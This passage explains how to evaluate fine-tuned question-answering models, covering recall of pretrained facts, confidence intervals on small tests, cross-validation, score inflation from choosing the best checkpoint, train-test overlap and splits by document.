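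Fine-tuning can also bring out facts that a model learned in pretraining but doesn't reliably give when asked. This takes far less training than teaching new ones. To study it, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering*, first measured what each pretrained model knew. For the fact that Painblanc is in France, they wrote 21 sentence openings, such as "Painblanc is located in", and had the model complete each one ten times. The fact's score is the share of the 210 completions that contain the right answer:

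$$R = \frac{\text{correct completions}}{21 \times 10}$$

A fact with 63 correct completions scores 0.3. The test uses many openings because a model may recall a fact after one wording but not another. Ye and colleagues sorted the facts into five groups, from those the model never recalled to those it recalled more than 75% of the time.

They then fine-tuned four models on questions about places, using facts from one group at a time. Most models did about as well with 60 questions as with any larger number, and 960 or more made them worse. One epoch on 60 questions in batches of 16 is only four updates. That is very little training for 60 new facts, considering that Qwen2.5-1.5B took several epochs to memorise its invented pairs. Ye and colleagues speculate that such brief training activates knowledge the model already has, and their results fit this idea. These are the scores of Qwen-2-7B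 on new questions after training on 60 facts from one of three groups, in per cent:

| Facts used in training | Never recalled | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never recalled | 7.9 | 34.9 | 57.8 | 66.2 | 72.7 | 47.9 |
| Recalled 50–75% of the time | 0.5 | 21.6 | 82.0 | 92.3 | 95.5 | 58.4 |
| Recalled over 75% of the time | 0.2 | 19.6 | 80.5 | 90.8 | 96.0 | 57.4 |

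The middle columns group the test questions by how often the model recalled the answer before fine-tuning. Training on unknown facts left the model much worse at questions about facts it knew well. One possible reason is that an example with an unknown answer rewards a plausible guess, while an example with a familiar answer rewards recall. Guessing would also explain the 7.9% accuracy on facts the model had never recalled, since a guess about which country a town is in will sometimes be right.

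The best training facts depend on the model. LLaMA-2-7B had its highest average, 54.9%, after training on facts it recalled up to 25% of the time, and its average was only about 4 points lower after training on unknown facts. When three models were trained on the same 60 questions, LLaMA-3-8B came within 1.4 points of its best 60-question score, but Qwen-2-7B fell 13.4 points short of its own. A dataset that works well for one model may therefore work badly for another, because the two can recall different facts.

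LLaMA-3-8B's average accuracy on new questions in the 2025 follow-up by Ye and colleagues shows how much the decline beyond 240 questions depended on the kind of fact:

| Facts used in training | 240 questions (%) | 1,920 questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never recalled | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Recalled up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 52.4 |
| Recalled 25–50% of the time | 59.3 | 58.8 |
| Recalled 50–75% of the time | 59.1 | 57.7 |
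| Recalled over 75% of the time | 54.0 | 55.2 |

The follow-up's largest drop, nearly 14 points, comes from comparing 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones. When both sizes use the same kind of fact, the largest drop is about 10 points.

Restoring the 20% of parameters that had changed most reversed nearly all of that drop, raising accuracy from 45.0% to 54.8%. The extra training seems to have made known facts harder to recall without erasing them.

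These averages give the five groups of test questions equal weight, although the groups differ in size. If every question counts equally instead, LLaMA-3-8B gets about 31% right after training on 1,920 unknown facts and 44% after training on 1,920 facts it recalled 25–50% of the time. The difference is about as large as with the equally weighted groups, but both scores are lower because most of the test questions are about facts the model hardly knew.

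### Partly known facts in real domain questions

Planted facts make it easy to tell what a model learned in fine-tuning because it could recall almost nothing about them before. This is usually harder to tell with real domain questions. For example, a model may have seen a design rule in pretraining and already recall it a third of the time. If it answers correctly after fine-tuning, it may have learned the rule from the training questions or just become better at recalling it.

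Real facts are also connected to one another, unlike an invented person's weight. The right torque for a bolt, for example, depends on its size and material, so a model that knows some engineering could estimate a figure it has never seen. Experiments with random facts may therefore underestimate how well a model generalises in a real field. They could also overestimate it, because a model may confuse a revised guideline with the version it already knows, but it has no earlier weight for an invented person to confuse with the new one.

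A specialist could check how much of this applies to their own questions by scoring the facts behind them before fine-tuning. For 200 questions, the method that uses 21 openings and ten completions per opening takes 42,000 short completions, a modest job for a small model. The specialist could then report accuracy separately for known and unknown facts. New questions about other known facts would show whether fine-tuning had improved the model's recall of such facts. For unknown facts, the fairer test would be to reword the training questions and ask others that depend on the same facts.

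## What accuracy on held-out questions can and cannot show

In the bridge study by Zhang, Tian and Zhang, fully fine-tuned BERT scored 100% on the test set and the other two models scored 67%. The test set had only six questions, so the difference is two answers, which is too small to show that one model is better than another.

### Margins of error on small tests

A test set is a sample of the questions users might ask, so a model's score can differ from its true accuracy by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that are reasonably consistent with the score. If a model answers all six questions in a test set correctly, the exact interval runs from 54% to 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 54% would get six independent questions right with probability $0.54^6$, or about 2.5%. The interval excludes lower accuracies because they would make a perfect score too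 unlikely.

| Result | Exact interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) | Normal approximation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 (full fine-tuning, test) | 54–100 | 61–100 | 100–100 |
| 4 of 6 (LoRA and home-built, test) | 22–96 | 30–90 | 29–104 |
| 18 of 20 (LoRA, validation) | 68–99 | 70–97 | 77–103 |
| 14 of 20 (home-built, validation) | 46–88 | 48–85 | 50–90 |

The LoRA model's generalisation gap on the test set was 33 points, but the exact interval runs from 4 to 78 points.

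The last column uses the formula that most papers rely on, where $\hat p$ is the observed accuracy and $n$ the number of questions:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

This formula is unreliable on small tests. A perfect score makes the square root zero, so the formula gives no margin of error. For a score of four out of six, it gives an upper limit of 104%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) checked the formula on simulated tests, where they knew each model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The Wilson interval, which calculates the expected spread from each possible true accuracy instead of from the observed score, contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it to the exact interval, which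 is usually wider than necessary.

Two of the bridge models each answered six test questions. One got all six right, and the other got four right. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. There are 66 ways to pick which two of the 12 answers are wrong, and in 30 of them both mistakes belong to the same model, so $p = 30/66 \approx 0.45$.

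The bridge study's validation results are more informative. Fully fine-tuned BERT answered 20 questions correctly and LoRA answered 18, which is again almost no evidence of a difference ($p = 0.49$). The home-built model answered 14 correctly, which is some evidence that it was worse than fully fine-tuned BERT ($p = 0.02$). Even that difference could be inflated if the team used validation scores to choose the epochs.

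Larger test sets reduce the margin of error, but slowly. At 80% accuracy on 400 questions, the margin is about 4 points either way, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

Comparing two models takes more questions still. Suppose one model's true accuracy is 80% and another's is 85%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, a developer needs about 900 questions per model if each model answers different ones. Testing both models on the same questions is more efficient, because questions that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If the models differ in true accuracy by $\Delta$, and exactly one of them is right on a share $q$ of the questions, the number needed is roughly

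$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{q-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

With $q = 0.15$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 460 questions, twice as many as the whole bridge dataset contains.

### What cross-validation adds

With five-fold cross-validation on all 226 bridge questions and an accuracy of 80%, the simple formula gives a margin of about 5 points.

The true margin is wider because the folds are not independent. Each question helps train four models and test the fifth, so one unusual question can affect every fold. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated a classification problem with 90 examples in *Cross-validation*. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss only 10% of the time.

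Two studies of other kinds of data found similar problems:

- Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, studied classifiers of brain scans. With about 100 examples, cross-validated accuracy was often 10 points too high or too low, while the simple formula for independent answers suggests about 7.
- Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran five-fold cross-validation on 2,047 datasets of tables. Intervals that researchers commonly compute from the spread between folds should have been right 95% of the time and were right 55% of the time.

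None of these experiments used fine-tuned language models, so the size of the error may differ for those models. But the error comes from reusing the same examples, which also happens when the model is BERT.

Cross-validation also doesn't measure the accuracy of the model that users will get. It trains five models, each on four-fifths of the data, and the developer usually then trains a final one on all of it. Bates and colleagues proved that, for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validated score estimates the average accuracy over many possible training sets better than it estimates the accuracy of one particular model. Cross-validation also can't detect a final run that fails because of an unlucky random seed.

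Some teams instead draw a random test set several times and average the results. This wastes data because, if a developer draws 20% of the questions five times, about a third never appear in a test set, while others appear two or three times. O'Connell and Speiser proved in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) that this uneven use adds noise, which ordinary cross-validation largely avoids for measures like accuracy. They also found that the main part of the variance doesn't depend on the number of folds, so a team gains little precision by using ten folds instead of five. Their theory doesn't account for differences between seeds.

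### Choosing the best version inflates its score

Suppose a developer trains several models with different seeds, and every one of them would answer 80% of new questions correctly. On 20 validation questions, each score has a standard deviation of 8.9 points, so some models will look better than others. If the models' mistakes are independent, the highest score is on average:

| Models compared | Best score on 20 questions (%) | Best score on 200 questions (%) |
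|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 90 | 83 |
| 10 | 93 | 84 |
| 20 | 95 | 85 |

A developer who picks the best of 20 models by validation score and reports that score could claim about 95% accuracy for a model whose true accuracy is 80%.

Real models often fail on the same hard questions, and checkpoints from neighbouring epochs of one run give mostly the same answers, so the inflation is usually smaller, though it can still be large. Suppose that on a 20-question test, all 20 versions get the same 14 questions right and the same two wrong, and each has an even chance of getting each of the other four right. Their average score is again 80%, but the best of the 20 scores 89% on average.

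Roth measured the effect of both kinds of choice on the tabular datasets, using AUC, a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect ranking. Picking the best of ten seeds inflated AUC by 0.045 on average, while using the test data to decide when to stop training inflated it by only 0.008. The smaller figure fits the idea that neighbouring versions perform similarly, although the models were much simpler than language models.

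Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, found much more score inflation with language models. A model repeatedly rewrote its own instructions and kept a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points above accuracy on new questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. The inflation came from choosing among many versions on the same few questions, not from fine-tuning, since the model's weights never changed.

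In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) analysed model versions saved during 75 fine-tuning runs, mostly on mathematics. They split the test questions in half, chose the version that was most accurate on one half, and compared it with the final version from the same run. The chosen version was on average 1.33 points better on the half used for choosing but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so almost all of the apparent improvement was luck. Each half had at least 250 questions, and a developer with only 20 should expect far more inflation.

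In a related test that used about 300 separate validation questions to choose among versions of the model, choosing by accuracy gave no measurable benefit over keeping the final version, and choosing by validation loss did about 0.7 points worse. A developer with only a few dozen validation questions may therefore do just as well to fix the number of epochs in advance. But these runs had at most 756 updates, and the final version would be a worse choice in a run long enough for accuracy to fall.

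Choosing a model version by a noisy measure doesn't always produce a bad model. *TrialJev* (2026) fine-tuned models to judge whether patients were eligible for clinical trials, and used the loss on just 15 patients to choose which version to keep. In one run, this loss jumped between 0.54 and 1.04 from version to version. When the team later scored different versions of two other runs on the test set, accuracy changed by 0.3 points or less, so the choice between them hardly mattered.

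To get a fair score with only 200 questions, a developer can nest one cross-validation inside another. The outer one sets aside 40 questions. The inner one divides the other 160 into five folds and uses them to choose the number of epochs. The developer then trains on all 160, tests on the 40, and repeats the procedure for each of the other four sets of 40. This takes 30 training runs, which is practical for a model like BERT on so few questions.

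### Test questions that repeat training questions

Accuracy on a test set can overstate what a model has learned if the set contains reworded training questions, even if the set is large and nobody has used it to make choices about the model. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, looked for such repeats in three well-known datasets whose creators had split the questions at random. For 1,000 test questions from each dataset, annotators read the training questions with similar answers and marked any with the same meaning.

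"Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets" reports that 27.5% of the test questions in WebQuestions, 32.5% in Natural Questions and 33.6% in TriviaQA repeat a training question. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. For example, one test question asked "who plays max voice in a goofy movie", and a training question asked "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

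Lewis and colleagues then scored existing systems separately on questions with and without overlap. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions:

| System | All questions | Question repeated from training | Only the answer appears in training | Answer not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder (reads retrieved passages) | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG (reads retrieved passages) | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
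| T5-11B (closed-book) | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART (closed-book) | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

The last row shows a lookup program that finds the closest training question and returns its answer, rather than a language model that writes answers. It did as well overall as BART. BART answered 26.5% of all the questions correctly but less than 1% of those whose answers it had not seen in training, so the overall score alone could mislead a reader about how well it answers new questions. The pattern was the same on the other two datasets, where BART scored 67.3% and 71.5% on repeated questions but 0.8% and 1.6% when the answer was new.

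Memorisation does not explain the whole difference. Questions with new answers tend to be about rarer things, so they would be harder even for a system that had memorised nothing. This may be partly why the systems that read retrieved passages also did worse on them.

Text repeated across training and test sets inflates scores. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) trained programs to sort purchases into categories from their descriptions. Random splits put identical descriptions in both the training and test sets. Putting identical descriptions in the same set lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned DistilBERT by 3.4 points on one dataset and 4.1 on another. A program that copied the category of the most similar training item lost 8.6 and 8.0 points. The correction therefore depends on the model, so subtracting a standard amount can't fix a published score.

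In a dataset of a few hundred questions, one person can look for repeats by hand. A program can list the training questions most similar to each test question, and a specialist can decide which ones are repeats. This check would have been useful for the software-library dataset from Porwal's team, because its test questions were very close to the training questions.

### New questions about familiar documents

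Even if a developer removes repeated questions, splitting the rest at random will leave most test questions about passages that the model has already trained on. The model may have memorised facts from those passages, or learned which of their phrases tend to be answers. A good score then shows that the model can answer new questions about familiar text, but not how it would handle a document it has never seen.

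The bridge dataset almost certainly has this problem, because 200 of its 226 questions went into the training set. If each passage had two questions, the chance that the other question on a test question's passage was in the training set would be 200 out of 225, or 89%. With three questions per passage, the chance that at least one of the other two was in the training set would be 99%. So unless nearly every question is about a different passage, which is unlikely in a single chapter, test accuracy shows almost nothing about how well the model answers questions on unfamiliar passages.

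This matters less if engineers will use the system only on that chapter, because they will be asking new questions about the same text. A random split is a fair test of that use once the team removes the repeated questions. It doesn't show that the system works for other chapters or other standards.

Asking several questions about one document also makes a test less precise than its number of questions suggests, because a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with school mathematics problems made by filling templates with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of scores between tests was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten problems each.

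A standard formula from survey statistics converts a clustered test into an equivalent number of independent questions:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

Here $V$ is the number of questions per document, and $\rho$ is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between documents. For a test of 200 questions, with ten on each of 20 documents and an accuracy of 80%, it gives:

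| $\rho$ | Equivalent independent questions | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 5.5 |
| 0.037 | 150 | 6.4 |
| 0.2 | 71 | 9.3 |
| 0.74 | 26 | 15.3 |

Qiu found a value of about 0.74 for the mathematics templates and about 0.037 for programming tasks from the same software project. The value for questions about one technical document is probably between those two, but a team would have to estimate it from its own results, and the estimate is unreliable with only a handful of documents. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for clustered questions still gave intervals that were too narrow on small tests.

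To test a model on new documents, a developer assigns whole documents to the training, validation and test sets, so that all questions about a document are in the same set. SQuAD uses this kind of split for its articles. In cross-validation, each document and its questions go into one fold. The score is often lower than with a random split of questions, and it varies more from fold to fold because each fold may contain only a few documents.

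Separate documents can also share much of their content. Technical standards come out in revised editions, and manuals for similar machines share whole pages. *SHELF* (2026) gives an extreme case from a collection in which eight models each wrote a version of the same 600 briefs. After a split by document, 598 of the briefs had versions on both sides. The developer therefore needs to group related documents first and keep each group on one side of the split.

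*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a collection of old Polish texts, describes a way to check for overlap between held-out and training documents. A program calculates what share of each held-out document's five-word sequences also occur in the training set. At first, 51 of 2,944 held-out documents had a share of at least 90%. The team moved every document with a share of 50% or more back to the training set and repeated the check until none remained, which took three rounds and moved 180 documents.

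In some fields, questions share people or things as well as documents. *CMT-RAG* (2026), whose questions require several facts, also keeps questions together when the same person or thing links their facts. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested detectors of false answers on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. One detector had an AUC of 0.904 when the questions were split at random and 0.765 when all questions about a scientist stayed together, although another change in the testing may explain part of that drop. A different detector's AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.908.

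For closed-book models, the right split depends on whether the held-out documents contain facts that appear nowhere else. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used documents about invented events to compare holding out some documents about every event with holding out every document about some events. Training improved the model's predictions of the answers more with the first split, because the remaining documents still covered all the events.

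### Questions from somewhere else

All of these splits take the test questions from one dataset, but users may phrase things differently, ask about newer documents, or want longer answers. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define good generalisation in terms of the new situations "we are interested in", and warn that models usually work much worse when conditions change. One reason is that a model can rely on a clue that happens to work in its own dataset, such as the answer nearly always being in the first sentence of the passage.

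Researchers can look for such problems by training a model on one dataset and testing it on others. For example, the RoBERTa model that Guo's team trained only on SQuAD had F1 scores ranging from 12.2 on contracts to 80.2 on film plots. Its performance depends so much on the new dataset that no single score can describe how well it generalises.

A drop in accuracy between datasets can also have simple causes, such as the longer answers in the contracts dataset. *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), a competition to test how well reading models generalise, reduced this problem by converting many datasets to one format, in which every answer was a span of the passage and every passage was cut to its first 800 tokens. *MultiQA* (2019) compared transfer between datasets using the same training procedure for each, so that differences in training would not be mistaken for differences in the data. Neither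 precaution makes the answers equally long, so a developer should still read some of the mistakes before attributing the drop to poor understanding.

More recent models can fail after a much smaller change. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) tested models on invented celebrities, each with a name and a description. After ordinary fine-tuning on sentences that gave the facts in one order, models had to supply the name from the description. Accuracy was close to zero, below the untuned model's score of about chance. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, regardless of the question.

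Held-out questions in the trained order could not have revealed this failure. Accuracy was high when the researchers gave a model the training facts in its prompt, had it write inferences from them, and added those inferences to the training data, so the facts did contain the information needed. If a model's training questions all ask for the torque of a named bolt, its test set should include some questions that give the torque and ask for the bolt, if users are likely to ask them.

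Small development sets can have quirks that the test set doesn't share. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that finds the research papers needed to answer a question. In its development set, 27 of the 29 questions that needed several papers needed exactly four, so the team made the system add papers until it had four. The test questions usually needed fewer. On the development set, 84% of the returned papers were relevant, compared with 45% on the test set. Trying the system without the extra papers would have exposed the mistake early, because adding them slightly lowered the score even on the development set.

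Data also often changes over time. On 14 tabular datasets with real dates, Roth found that random splits gave an AUC about 0.023 higher than splits by date. The gap could be much larger in a field that has just revised its standards, or close to zero in one that rarely changes.

The most direct test is a set of real questions from people who did not write the training data. Even 50 questions would be enough to detect a large drop in accuracy, like the fall of nearly 30 points on film subtitles in the study of indirect answers. But 50 would be too few to compare two good models, because the margin of error at 70% accuracy is about 13 points.

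| Test design | Claim that a good score supports | Main thing it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Validation questions used to choose the version | This version is probably not much worse than the others tried | Its accuracy on new questions |
| Random split with repeated questions left in | The model can answer a mixture of new and trained questions | How much of the score is memorisation |
| Random split with repeats kept together | The model can answer new questions about the same documents | Unfamiliar documents |
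| Split by groups of related documents | The model can answer similar questions about new documents of the same kind | Other people's ways of asking |
| Split by question author | The model can answer questions from other authors in the same project | New documents, unless the split also separates those |
| Questions from a later date | The model still worked at that date | Later changes |
| Real users' questions, or another dataset | The model works for those users or that dataset | Other users and other fields |
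| Reworded questions about trained facts, and questions that depend on them | A closed-book model can use what it memorised | Facts outside its training data |
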